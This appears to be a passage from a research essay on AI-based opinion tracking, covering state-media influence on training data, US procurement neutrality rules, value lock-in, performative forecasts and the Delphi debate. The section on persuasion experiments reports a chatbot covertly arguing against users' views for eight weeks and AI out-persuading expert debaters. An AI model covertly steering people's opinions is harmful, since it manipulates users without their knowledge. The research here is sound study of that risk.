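Santurkar and colleagues can answer part of this, because they reached the same conclusions after reordering the options and rewording the prompts. Moore and colleagues, whom Vasilyev also cites, found models fairly consistent across paraphrases, formats and languages, though less so on controversial topics. Bhatia and colleagues avoided the problem by using open-ended answers, and still found that the choice of training examples changed the stances. A tracking system has to produce percentages for fixed answer options, so that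 is the right format to test for this purpose.

The objection seems strong against treating one score as a model's politics. It is much weaker against experiments that change one data supplier and keep the questions and format the same, because any quirk of the format then affects both sides of the comparison.

A model can match the percentages on each question and still be wrong about how opinions go together. Suppose half of a population supports stricter gun laws and half supports higher taxes. If the same people support both, 50% of the population holds both views, compared with 25% if the views are unrelated. Kim and Lee's reconstruction of past views on marriage depended on information about how opinions go together.

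Williams and colleagues tested this with Phi-3 Mini, a small model, on 193 World Values Survey questions. To represent ten groups, such as Germans, women and conservatives, they either described the group in a prompt or used OpinionGPT, a set of versions of the same model that other researchers had fine-tuned on posts by group members in Reddit forums. OpinionGPT came closer to the real percentages than the prompts did for eight of the ten groups.

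They then measured how strongly the answers to each pair of questions were correlated across the groups, and compared the model's pattern with the real one. The correlation between the two patterns was 0.09 for OpinionGPT and 0.16 for the prompts, compared with 0.999 between two random halves of the real survey. OpinionGPT had better totals but reproduced the links between questions slightly less well, and both versions did poorly. These links come from the averages of ten groups, not from individuals, and one small model can't represent all models. But anyone choosing a data supplier because it improves the totals should also check the links.

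### State-controlled media

Governments that control the press supply training text on a large scale. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) traces the influence of this text from training data to models' answers in six studies, mostly on China. In CulturaX, a large open collection of web text, the researchers found 3.1 million Chinese documents that overlapped with media the state had scripted or curated. That is 1.64% of the Chinese documents, about 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents mentioning political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%. Commercial models also completed distinctive phrases from this material 3 to 10% of the time, which suggests that they were trained on it.

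To test whether such text changes a model, the researchers then gave Llama-2-13b, an open model, additional pretraining on it. After as few as 6,400 documents, its answers to political questions in Chinese were more favorable to the government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. Some of the effect carried over to other languages. They couldn't change the training of commercial models, so they asked those models the same questions in Chinese and English. Nine people, who didn't know which answer came from which language, found the Chinese answer more favorable to China's leaders and institutions in 75.3% of comparisons.

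Finally, Waight and colleagues compared 37 countries that each have one dominant language. Answers in the local language were more favorable to the government where the press was less free. This is a correlation, and countries with less press freedom also differ in many other ways. In an article for Good Authority, the team accepts that none of its studies proves the case alone but argues that together they are compelling. The pretraining experiment is the most persuasive part because the researchers changed only the text.

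Brandon Stewart, one of the researchers, told Princeton SPIA (2026) that governments' efforts to control public discussion can influence language models "sometimes unintentionally". Now that the effect is known, governments have a reason to influence models on purpose. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* studies a more direct method, the regulations that require Chinese companies to restrict politically sensitive content. More varied training text would reduce the first kind of influence, but not the effect of a legal order to withhold an answer.

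Opinion tracking risks mistaking enforced silence for agreement. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes how the developers of a European model filtered Russian text for this reason. Russia has effectively criminalized public statements that depart from the state's position on LGBT rights, so Russian web pages on the subject mostly express one view, whatever Russians privately think. The developers cite a Latvian media regulator's list of restricted sites as a basis for such filtering. The reasoning is sound, but the filter is also a supplier's choice. Some Russians do agree with their government, and removing too much text could make a model underestimate how many. A survey would be the natural check, but people may be afraid to answer it honestly.

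### The government as customer

The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order of July 23, 2025, requires U.S. federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Developers of these models may not intentionally build partisan judgments into the answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The order argues that ideology makes models inaccurate, and that the government shouldn't pay for inaccurate models even if it should hesitate to regulate what private customers buy. It gives the example of a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers in pictures because its developer had put diversity ahead of accuracy. This is a good example of a developer's rule causing a factual error, because a picture of the past can be checked.

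*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (OMB, 2025), the guidance issued by the White House budget office in December, gave agencies until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing rules. Agencies must ask vendors for basic documents, such as summaries of a model's training, and for a way for users to report biased answers. They may also ask for standing instructions to the model, the results of bias tests, and any changes made to satisfy a foreign government. All of this would help someone audit an opinion tracker.

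In June 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much federal purchasing, proposed a stricter contract clause. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) reports that under an earlier draft, contractors were to make commercial efforts to ensure neutrality, while under the new one they must ensure it. The government could test a model against its own benchmarks at any time and would have to reveal them only when it took action against a contractor. The law firm Venable (2026) quotes the clause's list of prohibited ways to introduce partisan judgments, which includes the selection of training data, fine-tuning and system prompts.

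Hickok (2026) thinks the policy is too weak, because vendors evaluate themselves and existing contracts get little scrutiny. Brookings, a research institute, argues that it politicizes AI and reverses the Biden administration's effort to guard against discrimination by automated systems. The order calls for neutrality but names only one ideology, diversity, equity and inclusion, as an example of dogma. GSA's June draft drops that example, but whoever writes the secret benchmarks still decides what neutrality means.

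The ban on partisan judgments covers only intentional ones, so it would not by itself cover a lean that comes from English-language web pages or the age of the raters. It could also cause problems for researchers who track opinion honestly. An estimate that 62% of Americans find gay relations morally acceptable is a factual claim, but an official who disliked it might still call it ideological. Researchers can defend the estimate by showing the poll it comes from.

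### Auditing the suppliers

An audit builds on the developer's record of survey methods and news sources, made before training. The developer should add the sets of example answers and the groups of raters to this record. For every supplier, the developer should also note who paid, which country and language the material came from, and what the developer removed. For state media, *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) offers a collection of 118 million articles. A developer could search training text for passages that match these articles, as Waight and colleagues did with Chinese sources.

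The next step is to find out how much each supplier matters by leaving it out. If $P$ is the system's estimate with all suppliers, $P_{-s}$ the estimate after retraining without supplier $s$, and $G$ the result of a new poll, two quantities are useful:

$$\text{influence}=W(P,P_{-s}),\qquad \text{benefit}=W(P_{-s},G)-W(P,G).$$

Suppose the full system estimates support for a policy at 58%. Without one news company's articles the estimate is 53%, and a new poll finds 52%. On a yes-or-no question the normalized distance is the difference in shares, so the articles' influence is 0.05 and their benefit is 0.01 − 0.06 = −0.05, which means they made the estimate worse. If the poll had found 58%, the influence would have been the same but the benefit would have been +0.05, so a supplier with a large influence doesn't necessarily make the estimate worse.

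Retraining on identical data can change the estimates slightly, so the developer should do this a few times and ignore any supplier whose removal changes the estimates no more than retraining alone usually does. Suppliers that repeat one another should be removed together. If two newspapers print the same agency stories, removing only one may not change the estimates, even though the agency's stories have a large effect on them.

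Most developers cannot retrain a large commercial model, but they can remove a supplier from the material they control, such as fine-tuning data or search results, and run the system again. They can also add a supplier's text to a small open model and see which way the answers move, as Waight and colleagues did with Llama. To compare companies, they can give several models the same questions in the same order on the same day, in more than one language. Pew's two models disagreed about the public on many questions. Disagreements like these show where the choice of supplier matters. Agreement between models is weaker evidence, since they may share sources.

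The last step is to publish the full prompt, the instructions to raters, the filters, the treatment of "don't know", the model version and the customer's name. Companies may worry that openness makes a test easier to game, which is presumably one reason for GSA's secret benchmarks. An opinion tracker can avoid that problem if its developers publish these details before an independent pollster chooses the test questions.

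## Checking whether the system changes the opinions it measures

The public also supplies the system's data, and it may read what the system publishes. Suppose a tracker reports that 40% of people in a region see nothing wrong with two men holding hands in the street, when the real figure has risen to 55%. Some of that 55% will keep quiet because they think they are in the minority, and a few may begin to doubt their own view. What they write online and tell pollsters will then be less approving, and the developer will train the next version on it. The 40% figure becomes slightly more accurate because people have moved toward it. Norms are probably the most vulnerable to this, since they depend on what people expect of one another.

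### From value lock to value lock-in

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) warned of "value lock", in which a model trained on a fixed collection of text keeps repeating older, less inclusive ways of describing people after the public has adopted newer ones. For example, the Black Lives Matter movement led to more articles about shootings of Black people, which would be missing from an earlier model's training data. Bender and colleagues recommended choosing and documenting training data carefully instead of using everything on the web.

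*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) added the models' effect on the public. Models learn people's beliefs, repeat them to users, and then learn again from the users they have influenced. Qiu and colleagues call the possible result "value lock-in" in their conference summary. Any belief that gains an early lead, old or new, could become entrenched while the alternatives disappear.

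### How people come to count the same evidence twice

In one formal model of this effect, an AI and $N-1$ people all try to estimate an unknown quantity. At each step, every person makes a new, imprecise observation and combines it with the AI's latest estimate. The AI combines everyone's estimates and broadcasts the result. People treat this result as independent evidence, although it includes their own earlier estimates, so they count the same evidence twice. The AI then learns from their overconfident estimates.

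Let $\lambda_1$ be the weight the AI gives to each person's stated confidence, and $\lambda_2$ the weight each person gives to the AI's. A weight of 1 means trusting the other as much as oneself. Confidence that starts with the AI reaches $N-1$ people, who each scale it by $\lambda_2$, and the AI scales what comes back by $\lambda_1$. One round trip therefore multiplies it by

$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2.$$

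If this product is above 1, old evidence gains weight with every round trip and outweighs the new observations, so the group becomes certain of a wrong answer. If it is 1 or below, everyone eventually reaches the truth. In simulations with a product of 1.1, all 15 runs settled on a false value.

With 100 people, two weights just above 0.1 are enough for lock-in. Lock-in looks almost inevitable for a chatbot with millions of users because the model assumes that the AI adds up its users' confidence. If the AI averages their confidence instead, $\lambda_1$ is $1/(N-1)$ and the number of users cancels out, so lock-in requires $\lambda_2$ to be above 1, meaning that people trust the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust in each member tends to fall as a group grows and that fact-checking works against lock-in.

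### Simulated believers and real chat logs

To see how this might work in ordinary language, the researchers had GPT-4.1 Nano play 100 people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum. The same model played an authority that summarized all the opinions and sent the summary back to them. On all four topics, opinions gathered near one end of the scale. On one topic, they started split between two camps and were almost identical after 200 rounds. But the researchers had told the simulated people how much to trust the authority and given them no new outside evidence. Synthetic respondents also tend to agree with one another too much, so real people would probably converge less.

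The evidence from real users comes from WildChat, the collection of ChatGPT conversations that other researchers have used for post-training. It covers 167,062 users over about a year. Qiu and colleagues extracted the concepts in users' messages, arranged them in a tree of related ideas, and measured diversity as

$$D=1-\frac{\log \mathbb{E}\big[\,|T|/|T_{uv}|\,\big]}{\log |T|}.$$

Here $|T|$ is the size of the whole tree and $|T_{uv}|$ is the size of the smallest branch containing two randomly chosen concepts, $u$ and $v$. $D$ is 1 if all the concepts are unrelated and 0 if they are identical.

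The diversity of concepts related to morality, politics or religion fell over the year among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 Turbo users. The researchers then found that the trend turned downward at each of three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. The evidence for the third downturn is weak because four of their five other measures showed no clear change at that date. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures fell after updates, but only two falls were clearly distinguishable from chance.

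The drops could easily have other causes. The study measured what people typed into a chatbot, which is a poor guide to what they believe. A new version of the chatbot may be better at certain tasks, or more reluctant to discuss politics, and either could immediately narrow the range of subjects, whereas beliefs would probably take longer to change. Tracking the same users over time rules out a change in who used the site, but not in what they used it for. The argument also depends on OpenAI having trained each version on newer human data, which outsiders can't check. Qiu and colleagues say they aren't certain why the drops occurred, and suggest that AI companies run randomized experiments.

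### How much a lagging system could slow change

A simple illustrative model gives a sense of the possible size of the effect. Suppose opinion would move $d$ points a year by itself. A system reports the opinion of $L$ years ago, and each year people close a fraction $a$ of the gap between their current opinion and the reported one. If opinion settles into a steady rate of $r$ points a year, the report is always $rL$ points behind and pulls opinion back by $arL$ points a year. So $r=d-arL$, which gives

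$$r=\frac{d}{1+aL}.$$

With $d=1$, $a=0.1$ and $L=5$, change slows from 1 point a year to 0.67. Over 30 years, opinion would move 20 points instead of 30.

| Pull ($a$) | Lag in years ($L$) | Change in points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.83 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.67 |
| 0.01 | 5 | 0.95 |

In this model, the system slows opinion change but never stops it, and it would slow a backlash by the same proportion as a liberal trend. A system with no lag has no effect, however much people trust it.

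Nobody has measured $a$, the number that matters most. It depends on how many people see the estimates and how much their opinions move, and it could be negative if they react against what they read. Surveys give a rough idea of $d$. For example, acceptance of gay and lesbian relations in Gallup's series rose by about 1.5 points a year between 2001 and 2022. The value of $L$ is a guess based on average measured lags of 4.5 to 7 years, which may be largely due to chance.

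### What the persuasion experiments can show

The nearest evidence on $a$ comes from chatbots that researchers instructed to change people's minds. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone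 into a debate.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI systems openly trying to persuade people changed their views on British policy issues by 4.6 points more than elite debaters did and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. The advantage seems to come from the amount of information the AI gave. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and only tied with debaters who had practiced against it. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive.

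The effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later. An earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), found that 36 to 42% of the effect it measured remained after one month. A single conversation therefore has little lasting effect, but people may consult a chatbot every day.

Evidence is mixed on whether chatbots change people's opinions when they aren't trying to persuade anyone. In the voice conversations in *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a chatbot with no side to argue moved opinion by 0.37 points on a scale from −5 to 5, compared with 0.96 for one arguing in the same direction. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found no detectable effect from ordinary informational chats. Its estimate was precise enough to rule out the smallest effect the researchers had decided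 beforehand would matter.

None of these experiments measured the influence of a tracking system. The covert chatbot pushed people in different directions, depending on their starting views, while a lagging tracker would push everyone toward the same outdated figure for years. The chatbots also gave arguments, whereas a report that 60% of people approve of something could change minds only by changing what people think is normal. The one-point result is a good reason to doubt that ordinary chatbot use moves opinion quickly, but it can't be used to estimate $a$. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds no evidence so far of strong AI persuasion outside experiments.

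### Campaigns that listen to simulated voters

When politicians act on a system's estimates, the system can also affect people who never see those estimates. In *Fake Plastic Voters*, Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues (2026) set out when a party could reasonably use a simulated focus group, in which synthetic respondents discuss a subject with each other. They rule it out entirely for learning how voters make sense of politics. Simulated answers tend to match what the questioner wants to hear, drift from the assigned character and suppress minority views. The authors would allow simulated groups for comparing draft messages in low-risk internal work, but would require more real data about voters as the risk increases, and testing on real people before any major decision.

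Novelli and colleagues also warn of "results shopping", in which a party faction keeps commissioning simulations until one supports its position. Factions already use human focus groups selectively, but simulations are so cheap that a faction can run many more of them.

In Karpas (2026), *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies campaign technology, worries that politicians will learn from AI what the public thinks and then reflect that artificial picture back to the public. Pew's trial suggests how this might happen. Almost all of its synthetic Republicans approved of the strikes on Iran, but a third of real Republicans did not. A Republican candidate who believed the simulation would see little reason to express doubts. Republicans who didn't approve would then hear fewer politicians on their side, and some might change their minds, bringing the next real poll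 closer to the simulation.

Simulated opinion has already reached the public as if it were real. According to the New Statesman (2026), Axios cited a figure in March 2026 on trust in doctors and nurses that came from Aaru, a company that simulates respondents. The article did not initially disclose that the figure came from simulated respondents.

Some campaign tools measure opinion and try to change it in the same conversation. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes chatbots that text voters, record what they care about and sometimes argue with them. One Democratic firm had sent over 3 million messages, which led to about 35,000 conversations, or roughly one for every 86 messages. The resulting record of opinion covers only those conversations, and some of the answers may come from voters the chatbot had already influenced.

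### Forecasts that help bring about their own results

Researchers call a prediction performative if making it changes the outcome. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, traces the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because people react to them. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that a forecast can remain correct after people react to it.

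Perdomo and colleagues brought the problem into machine learning in 2020. Ordinary training assumes that the data stay the same whichever model the developer releases. In their framework, releasing a model $f$ produces its own distribution of data, $\mathcal{D}(f)$, and the developer should judge the model by its error on that distribution:

$$\text{performative risk}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}(f)}\big[(y-f(x))^2\big].$$

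A low error can be misleading, however. Suppose 50% of people would support a policy if nobody published a forecast, and a system publishes a forecast of 60%. If publication moves support a fraction $c$ of the way to the forecast, a later poll will show $50+10c$ percent, and the forecast will appear to be off by only $10(1-c)$ points. With $c=0.8$, the poll shows 58%, so a ten-point error looks like a two-point one. If $c$ is negative, publication moves opinion away from the forecast, as when a prediction of heavy traffic sends drivers onto other roads.

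Perdomo proves that a system can match the outcomes perfectly by one standard and still be useless. Suppose that forecasting a 50% chance of support for everyone made each person equally likely to support or oppose a policy. The forecast would be exactly right about the average but would not distinguish supporters from opponents, even if a different forecast would have left people's answers easy to predict.

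Comparing a published estimate with a new poll can't show whether the estimate changed people's opinions. Pew avoided this problem by publishing its synthetic results only after the polls were over.

### Testing with people who haven't seen the estimates

*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats the release of a prediction as an intervention, so researchers can study its effects with a randomized experiment. They could draw a probability sample, regularly show half the people the system's estimates, and show the rest similar reports on unrelated subjects. A separate pollster would ask both groups their opinions before the experiment and a year later, without mentioning the system. If the system estimates support at 50%, and support is 60% in the unexposed group and 59% in the exposed group, seeing the estimates has moved opinion about a tenth of the way toward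 them. Multiplying that fraction by the share of the public who see the estimates gives a rough value for $a$.

Detecting a one-point difference with a single yes-or-no question at the end would require nearly 40,000 people in each group. Asking the same people before and after reduces that number considerably, and so does a finer answer scale. Testing an estimate that is far from current opinion also helps, because the same value of $a$ then produces a larger shift.

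Keeping existing chatbot users unexposed is harder, but possible. iProfesional's *Un experimento sin ChatGPT en el trabajo midió menos soledad* describes an experiment in which researchers paid 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI for either 14 days or one day, while a browser extension blocked 36 AI services. The experiment measured loneliness, not opinion, and a fifth of the participants dropped out. A similar design could test political views, although two weeks is short for values that change over years.

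Participants in an unexposed group still talk to people who have seen the estimates and hear politicians who have acted on them. To include those effects, a developer could release estimates in some randomly chosen regions and delay them in others. National politics would still reach both sets of regions, so this comparison would miss part of the effect of synthetic polls on campaigns.

A cheaper check is to choose some survey questions at random and never publish estimates for them. If opinion moves toward the system's figures on the published questions but not on the unpublished ones, the published estimates are probably influencing it. The survey should recruit people by address and use interviewers, to keep out machine-written answers. The developer should keep the survey's answers out of the training data and remove news stories that only repeat the system's estimates before training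 the next version.

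## Deciding what measured opinion may be used for

A developer who solved every problem described so far would still have to decide what a machine should do with the figures. The system would give the exact share of people who hold each view and keep up with every change, and publishing its figures would influence nobody.

### The missing premise

Majority approval of X does not by itself show that a machine should treat X as permissible, though people often argue as if it did. That conclusion also requires the premise that a machine ought to treat as permissible whatever most people approve of. A survey cannot establish this premise, because even if 90% of people said that machines should follow the majority, the result would only show what people think. Philosophers usually credit David Hume with pointing out this gap between "is" and "ought" in the 18th century.

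A machine that follows opinion also needs a rule for things most people disapprove of, and the obvious rule is to treat them as wrong. Gallup's *U.S. Approval of Interracial Marriage at New High of 94%* (2021) covers years when most Americans disapproved of interracial marriage. In those years, a machine with this rule would have treated such marriages as wrong, even if it had measured opinion perfectly.

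| Poll | Americans who approved of marriage between Black and white people | How a machine following the majority would have treated it |
|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 4% | As wrong |
| 1968 | 20% | As wrong |
| Last poll before 1997 | 48% | Unclear, because neither side had a majority |
| 1997 | 64% | As permissible |
| 2021 | 94% | As permissible |

The Supreme Court legalized marriages between Black and white people nationwide in 1967, 30 years before most Americans approved of them. More people disapproved than approved until 1983, according to Gallup's *Record-High 86% Approve of Black-White Marriages*. A chatbot that followed opinion would have discouraged couples from legal marriages for much of that time. The poll question also wasn't about the law, and someone could disapprove of a marriage while thinking the couple had a right to marry.

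The later shift in public opinion, to 94% in 2021, doesn't show that the 1958 majority was wrong unless we again assume that the majority is right. Anyone who thinks the 1958 majority was wrong needs a reason that already applied then, such as the harm to couples who could not marry.

### Where opinion might get its authority

One possible reason to follow public opinion is that people should have a say in rules that affect them. Nobody elected the companies whose values enter a model in post-training. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) argues that principles for AI are legitimate only if people have a recognized right to discuss and influence them. It adds that no individual has a monopoly on the truth, which is another reason to hear from many people. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) likewise favors principles that come from a fair process of social deliberation and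 that people actively endorse.

This argument supports asking people much more strongly than it supports obeying a national poll. In 1968, 56% of non-white Americans approved of interracial marriage, compared with 17% of white Americans. Counting everyone equally gave the decision to a white majority, most of whom would never have been part of such a marriage. The result also depends on which population is polled. In 1991, 60% of people in the West approved, but only 33% in the South did. A developer can't determine from these figures whose majority should count.

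Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whether or not anyone agrees with them. On that view, interracial marriage was as permissible in 1958 as in 2021, and polls are at most evidence of what is permissible. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) suggests that a realist could defend polls as good evidence because averaging many moral judgments may approach the truth, just as averaging many guesses approaches the number of marbles in a jar.

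A theorem the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785 shows when this works. Suppose 1,001 people vote on a yes-or-no question, and each independently has a 55% chance of being right. The majority will be right more than 99.9% of the time. If each person has only a 45% chance, the majority will be right less than 0.1% of the time. So a large majority is strong evidence only if people are more likely to be right than wrong and don't simply copy one another. Americans in 1958 had learned their views on race from the same laws, schools and neighbors. A developer can check a crowd's guess about marbles by counting them, but would need some other way to know whether the crowd is reliable on a moral question, and a poll can't provide it.

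Relativists think that moral claims are true only relative to a culture or a time, while constructivists think that people build morality out of attitudes they already have. On both views, a survey of shared attitudes measures part of what makes the norms, as well as evidence about them. This is clearly right about manners. If a kiss on the cheek is a normal greeting in France and a rude one in Vietnam, that is because French and Vietnamese people expect different things. But a bare majority rarely makes a norm, because a society where 52% of people disapprove of something and 48% see nothing wrong with it is still divided over it.

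Constructivists such as Christine Korsgaard and Sharon Street also look beyond the answers people give. Jiang and colleagues describe constructivists as starting with people's conflicting intuitions and trying to extract the most basic principles that are consistent with one another. An American in 1958 who believed in equal treatment under the law but opposed interracial marriage might have had to give up one of those views. A relativist who considers only the attitudes people report can't appeal to that inconsistency, and has to accept that interracial marriage was wrong for Americans in 1958.

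Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, proposed another target in his 2004 essay *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. A powerful AI would act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, but only where those wishes agreed. The idea is appealing in the case of interracial marriage, because much of the opposition rested on false beliefs about race, and people who lost those beliefs might have dropped their objection too. But pollsters can't interview better-informed versions of people, so extrapolated opinions can't be tested against hidden answers, as Kim and Lee tested their reconstructed ones. Whoever decides what counts as better information would also have great influence over the result.

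Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes six things an AI could follow: people's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests or values. Yudkowsky's target is a kind of ideal preference. Gabriel argues that the central task is to find fair principles that people with very different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection, rather than the true ones. For systems used worldwide, *The Challenge of Value Alignment* describes one aspiration as a "global overlapping consensus", in which people accept the same principles, possibly for different reasons.

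The philosopher John Rawls tested fairness by asking what rules people would choose if they didn't know what position they would have in society. People who didn't know their own race would have little reason to accept a ban on interracial marriage, however popular it was. A survey can show how many people endorse a principle, but not whether they reached it fairly. People also disagree about what is fair, so under Gabriel's approach, part of the argument would be about how to design the procedure.

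### Progress or drift

A developer might hope to avoid these arguments by following the direction of change instead of the current majority. Between 1958 and 1968, approval of interracial marriage rose by 1.6 points a year. A machine that extended this trend would have predicted majority approval by about 1987, ten years too early, and could have adopted that view before most people did.

Ghenis, who used language models to forecast answers to the GSS, presents forecasting as a way to avoid choosing a moral framework and to quantify moral uncertainty. But a 70% chance that most people will approve of something in 2050 does not measure how likely it is to be right. A developer who aligns a model with forecast values is still choosing a moral framework, one in which later views are better.

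The economist Robin Hanson disputes that assumption in *Old Folks See Culture Change*, on the blog Overcoming Bias. He lists changes he has seen in his lifetime, including declines in religion, patriotism and militarism, greater acceptance of gay and transgender people, and higher expectations of parents. He writes that nobody chose these changes in advance or evaluated them afterward, and that people had heard and rejected the arguments for them long ago. He thinks that most possible cultures would work badly, that older cultures worked because strong selection had weeded out the ones that didn't, and that modern societies are now drifting away from them.

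Hanson's argument is a good reason not to treat a trend as proof of improvement, but a weaker reason to prefer the older values, because selection favors cultures that survive, and slave-owning societies survived for centuries. People need a standard other than the direction of a change to decide whether it is progress or drift.

In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to have machines learn from the direction of past moral change. They worried that models trained on present-day opinion would contribute to value lock-in. They collected 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022 and trained two Llama 3 models on each of nine centuries to represent the people of that time. They used a questionnaire to express each model's values as 19 numbers. The researchers set three tasks: keeping up with values as they changed from century to century, predicting later values, and interacting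 with simulated people whose values the AI could influence.

The results don't show that extrapolation works better than retraining on each century's values. With one standard training method, retraining scored highest even on the prediction task, at 31.7, compared with 30.1 for the more elaborate of two extrapolation methods. With another, that extrapolation method won by 29.5 to 23.3. The simpler extrapolation method never came first on any task. Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory, and they acknowledge that the historical models reflect past values only to a limited extent and that the text lacks cultural variety. More than 99% of it is in English. The time steps are also so coarse that approval of interracial marriage went from 4% to 64% within a single one.

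The researchers say they made no assumptions about the direction of moral progress, but the prediction and interaction tasks count whatever came later as progress, because the score rises as values get closer to those of later centuries. The researchers didn't specify in advance that, for example, abolishing slavery was an improvement, but if slavery had returned in the 21st century, a model that predicted its return would have scored well.

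### Delphi and its critics

Jiang and colleagues built Delphi, a model whose descriptions of opinion take the form of moral verdicts. They trained it on 1.7 million judgments of everyday situations, compiled from earlier datasets that relied on paid online workers. When a user typed "killing a bear", Delphi answered "it's wrong". Adding "to save a child" changed the answer to "it's okay", and replacing that with "to please a child" changed it back.

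Delphi matched the workers' judgments 92.8% of the time on situations it hadn't seen. The 2021 paper calls these matches correct judgments. The journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), describes them more carefully as matches with the workers' labels and notes that the workers were mainly educated white Americans.

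The public could use Delphi from October 2021. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that visitors soon got racist, sexist and pro-genocidal answers from it. Within days the website carried a disclaimer, and users later had to accept terms before asking anything. Some failures had little to do with public opinion. Delphi answered "okay" to "performing genocide if it creates jobs", a judgment few of the workers would have accepted. It also labeled practicing the drums fine at 12:15 p.m. but rude at 12:30.

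Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* that fixing such mistakes would not be enough. Calling something wrong is a prescription, they write, so a model that does so creates and reinforces norms whatever its developers intend. They also object to the "tyranny of the mean". The average of many guesses at an ox's weight can be close to the truth because the ox has a weight that someone can check, but averaging moral judgments treats the prevailing view as the right one. Their example is prejudice against Roma, which most people share in some parts of Europe.

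Their deeper objection is that moral views change through argument, and nobody can argue with Delphi or hold it responsible. Slavery ended and gay people gained acceptance because some people disputed what most others believed. The workers who supplied Delphi's judgments also don't control what it does with them. Talat and colleagues call deriving norms from collected judgments "populism without democracy", because it appeals to the majority without letting anyone take part. They add that the data mix morality with other things, such as advice not to drink soy milk if you are allergic to it.

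Jiang and colleagues replied to *A Word on Machine Ethics* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2021), an earlier draft of the critique, in a revised version of their 2021 paper. They compare Delphi to the World Values Survey, which reports what people in each country believe without implying that anyone should agree. They say that acting on the majority's views would require further arguments, which they don't offer, and they oppose using Delphi to make decisions for people. Talat and colleagues had also argued that contradictory judgments can't be the basis for one consistent ethical system. Jiang and colleagues answer that moral philosophers routinely start from conflicting intuitions and revise both intuitions and principles until they fit together, a method Rawls called reflective equilibrium.

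The reply is right about conflicting intuitions, although Delphi does no such revision. The comparison with the World Values Survey is less convincing because the survey publishes the percentage choosing each answer, while Delphi's answers include neither percentages nor any information about whose opinions they represent. Jiang and colleagues also used Delphi to steer another model toward more moral stories. That experiment went beyond describing the workers' judgments and used them to change what a machine did.

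The researchers' own test of Delphi for prejudice used a standard from outside the data. They combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 groups to produce statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi's answers disagreed with 1.3% of the statements overall and 6.1% of those about rich, poor and other economic groups. When the statements said that people "should have" the right, the answers disagreed with only 0.2%. The researchers counted every disagreement as an error without polling anyone, and they accept that using the Declaration overrides the views of anyone who supports slavery.

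In the journal version, Jiang and colleagues combined Delphi with ten moral rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as not killing and not causing pain. Accuracy rose by 3.7 points on morally charged trick questions and fell by 2.0 points on the original data. The researchers say they used Gert's rules to show that the approach could work, not because they endorse them. A developer of a real product would have to defend the choice of rules, and the 1.7 million judgments wouldn't be enough to justify it. Jiang and colleagues conclude that Delphi "certainly is not ready" to be an authoritative guide for people's everyday ethical decisions.

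### Asking the public to write the rules

A company can ask people what the rules should be instead of inferring them from opinions about other things. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organization, had about 1,000 Americans propose principles for a chatbot and vote on them (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, *Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024). The researchers used the votes to select statements, then grouped and rewrote them by hand into a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), the resulting model performed at least as well as one trained on Anthropic's own constitution.

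The public's influence had limits. Four of the researchers turned the statements into principles, and Anthropic decided what to do with the result. It later added one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet tested how closely a model trained this way follows each principle in its constitution, so winning the vote didn't guarantee that the model would follow a principle. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* warns that the process is a kind of majority rule.

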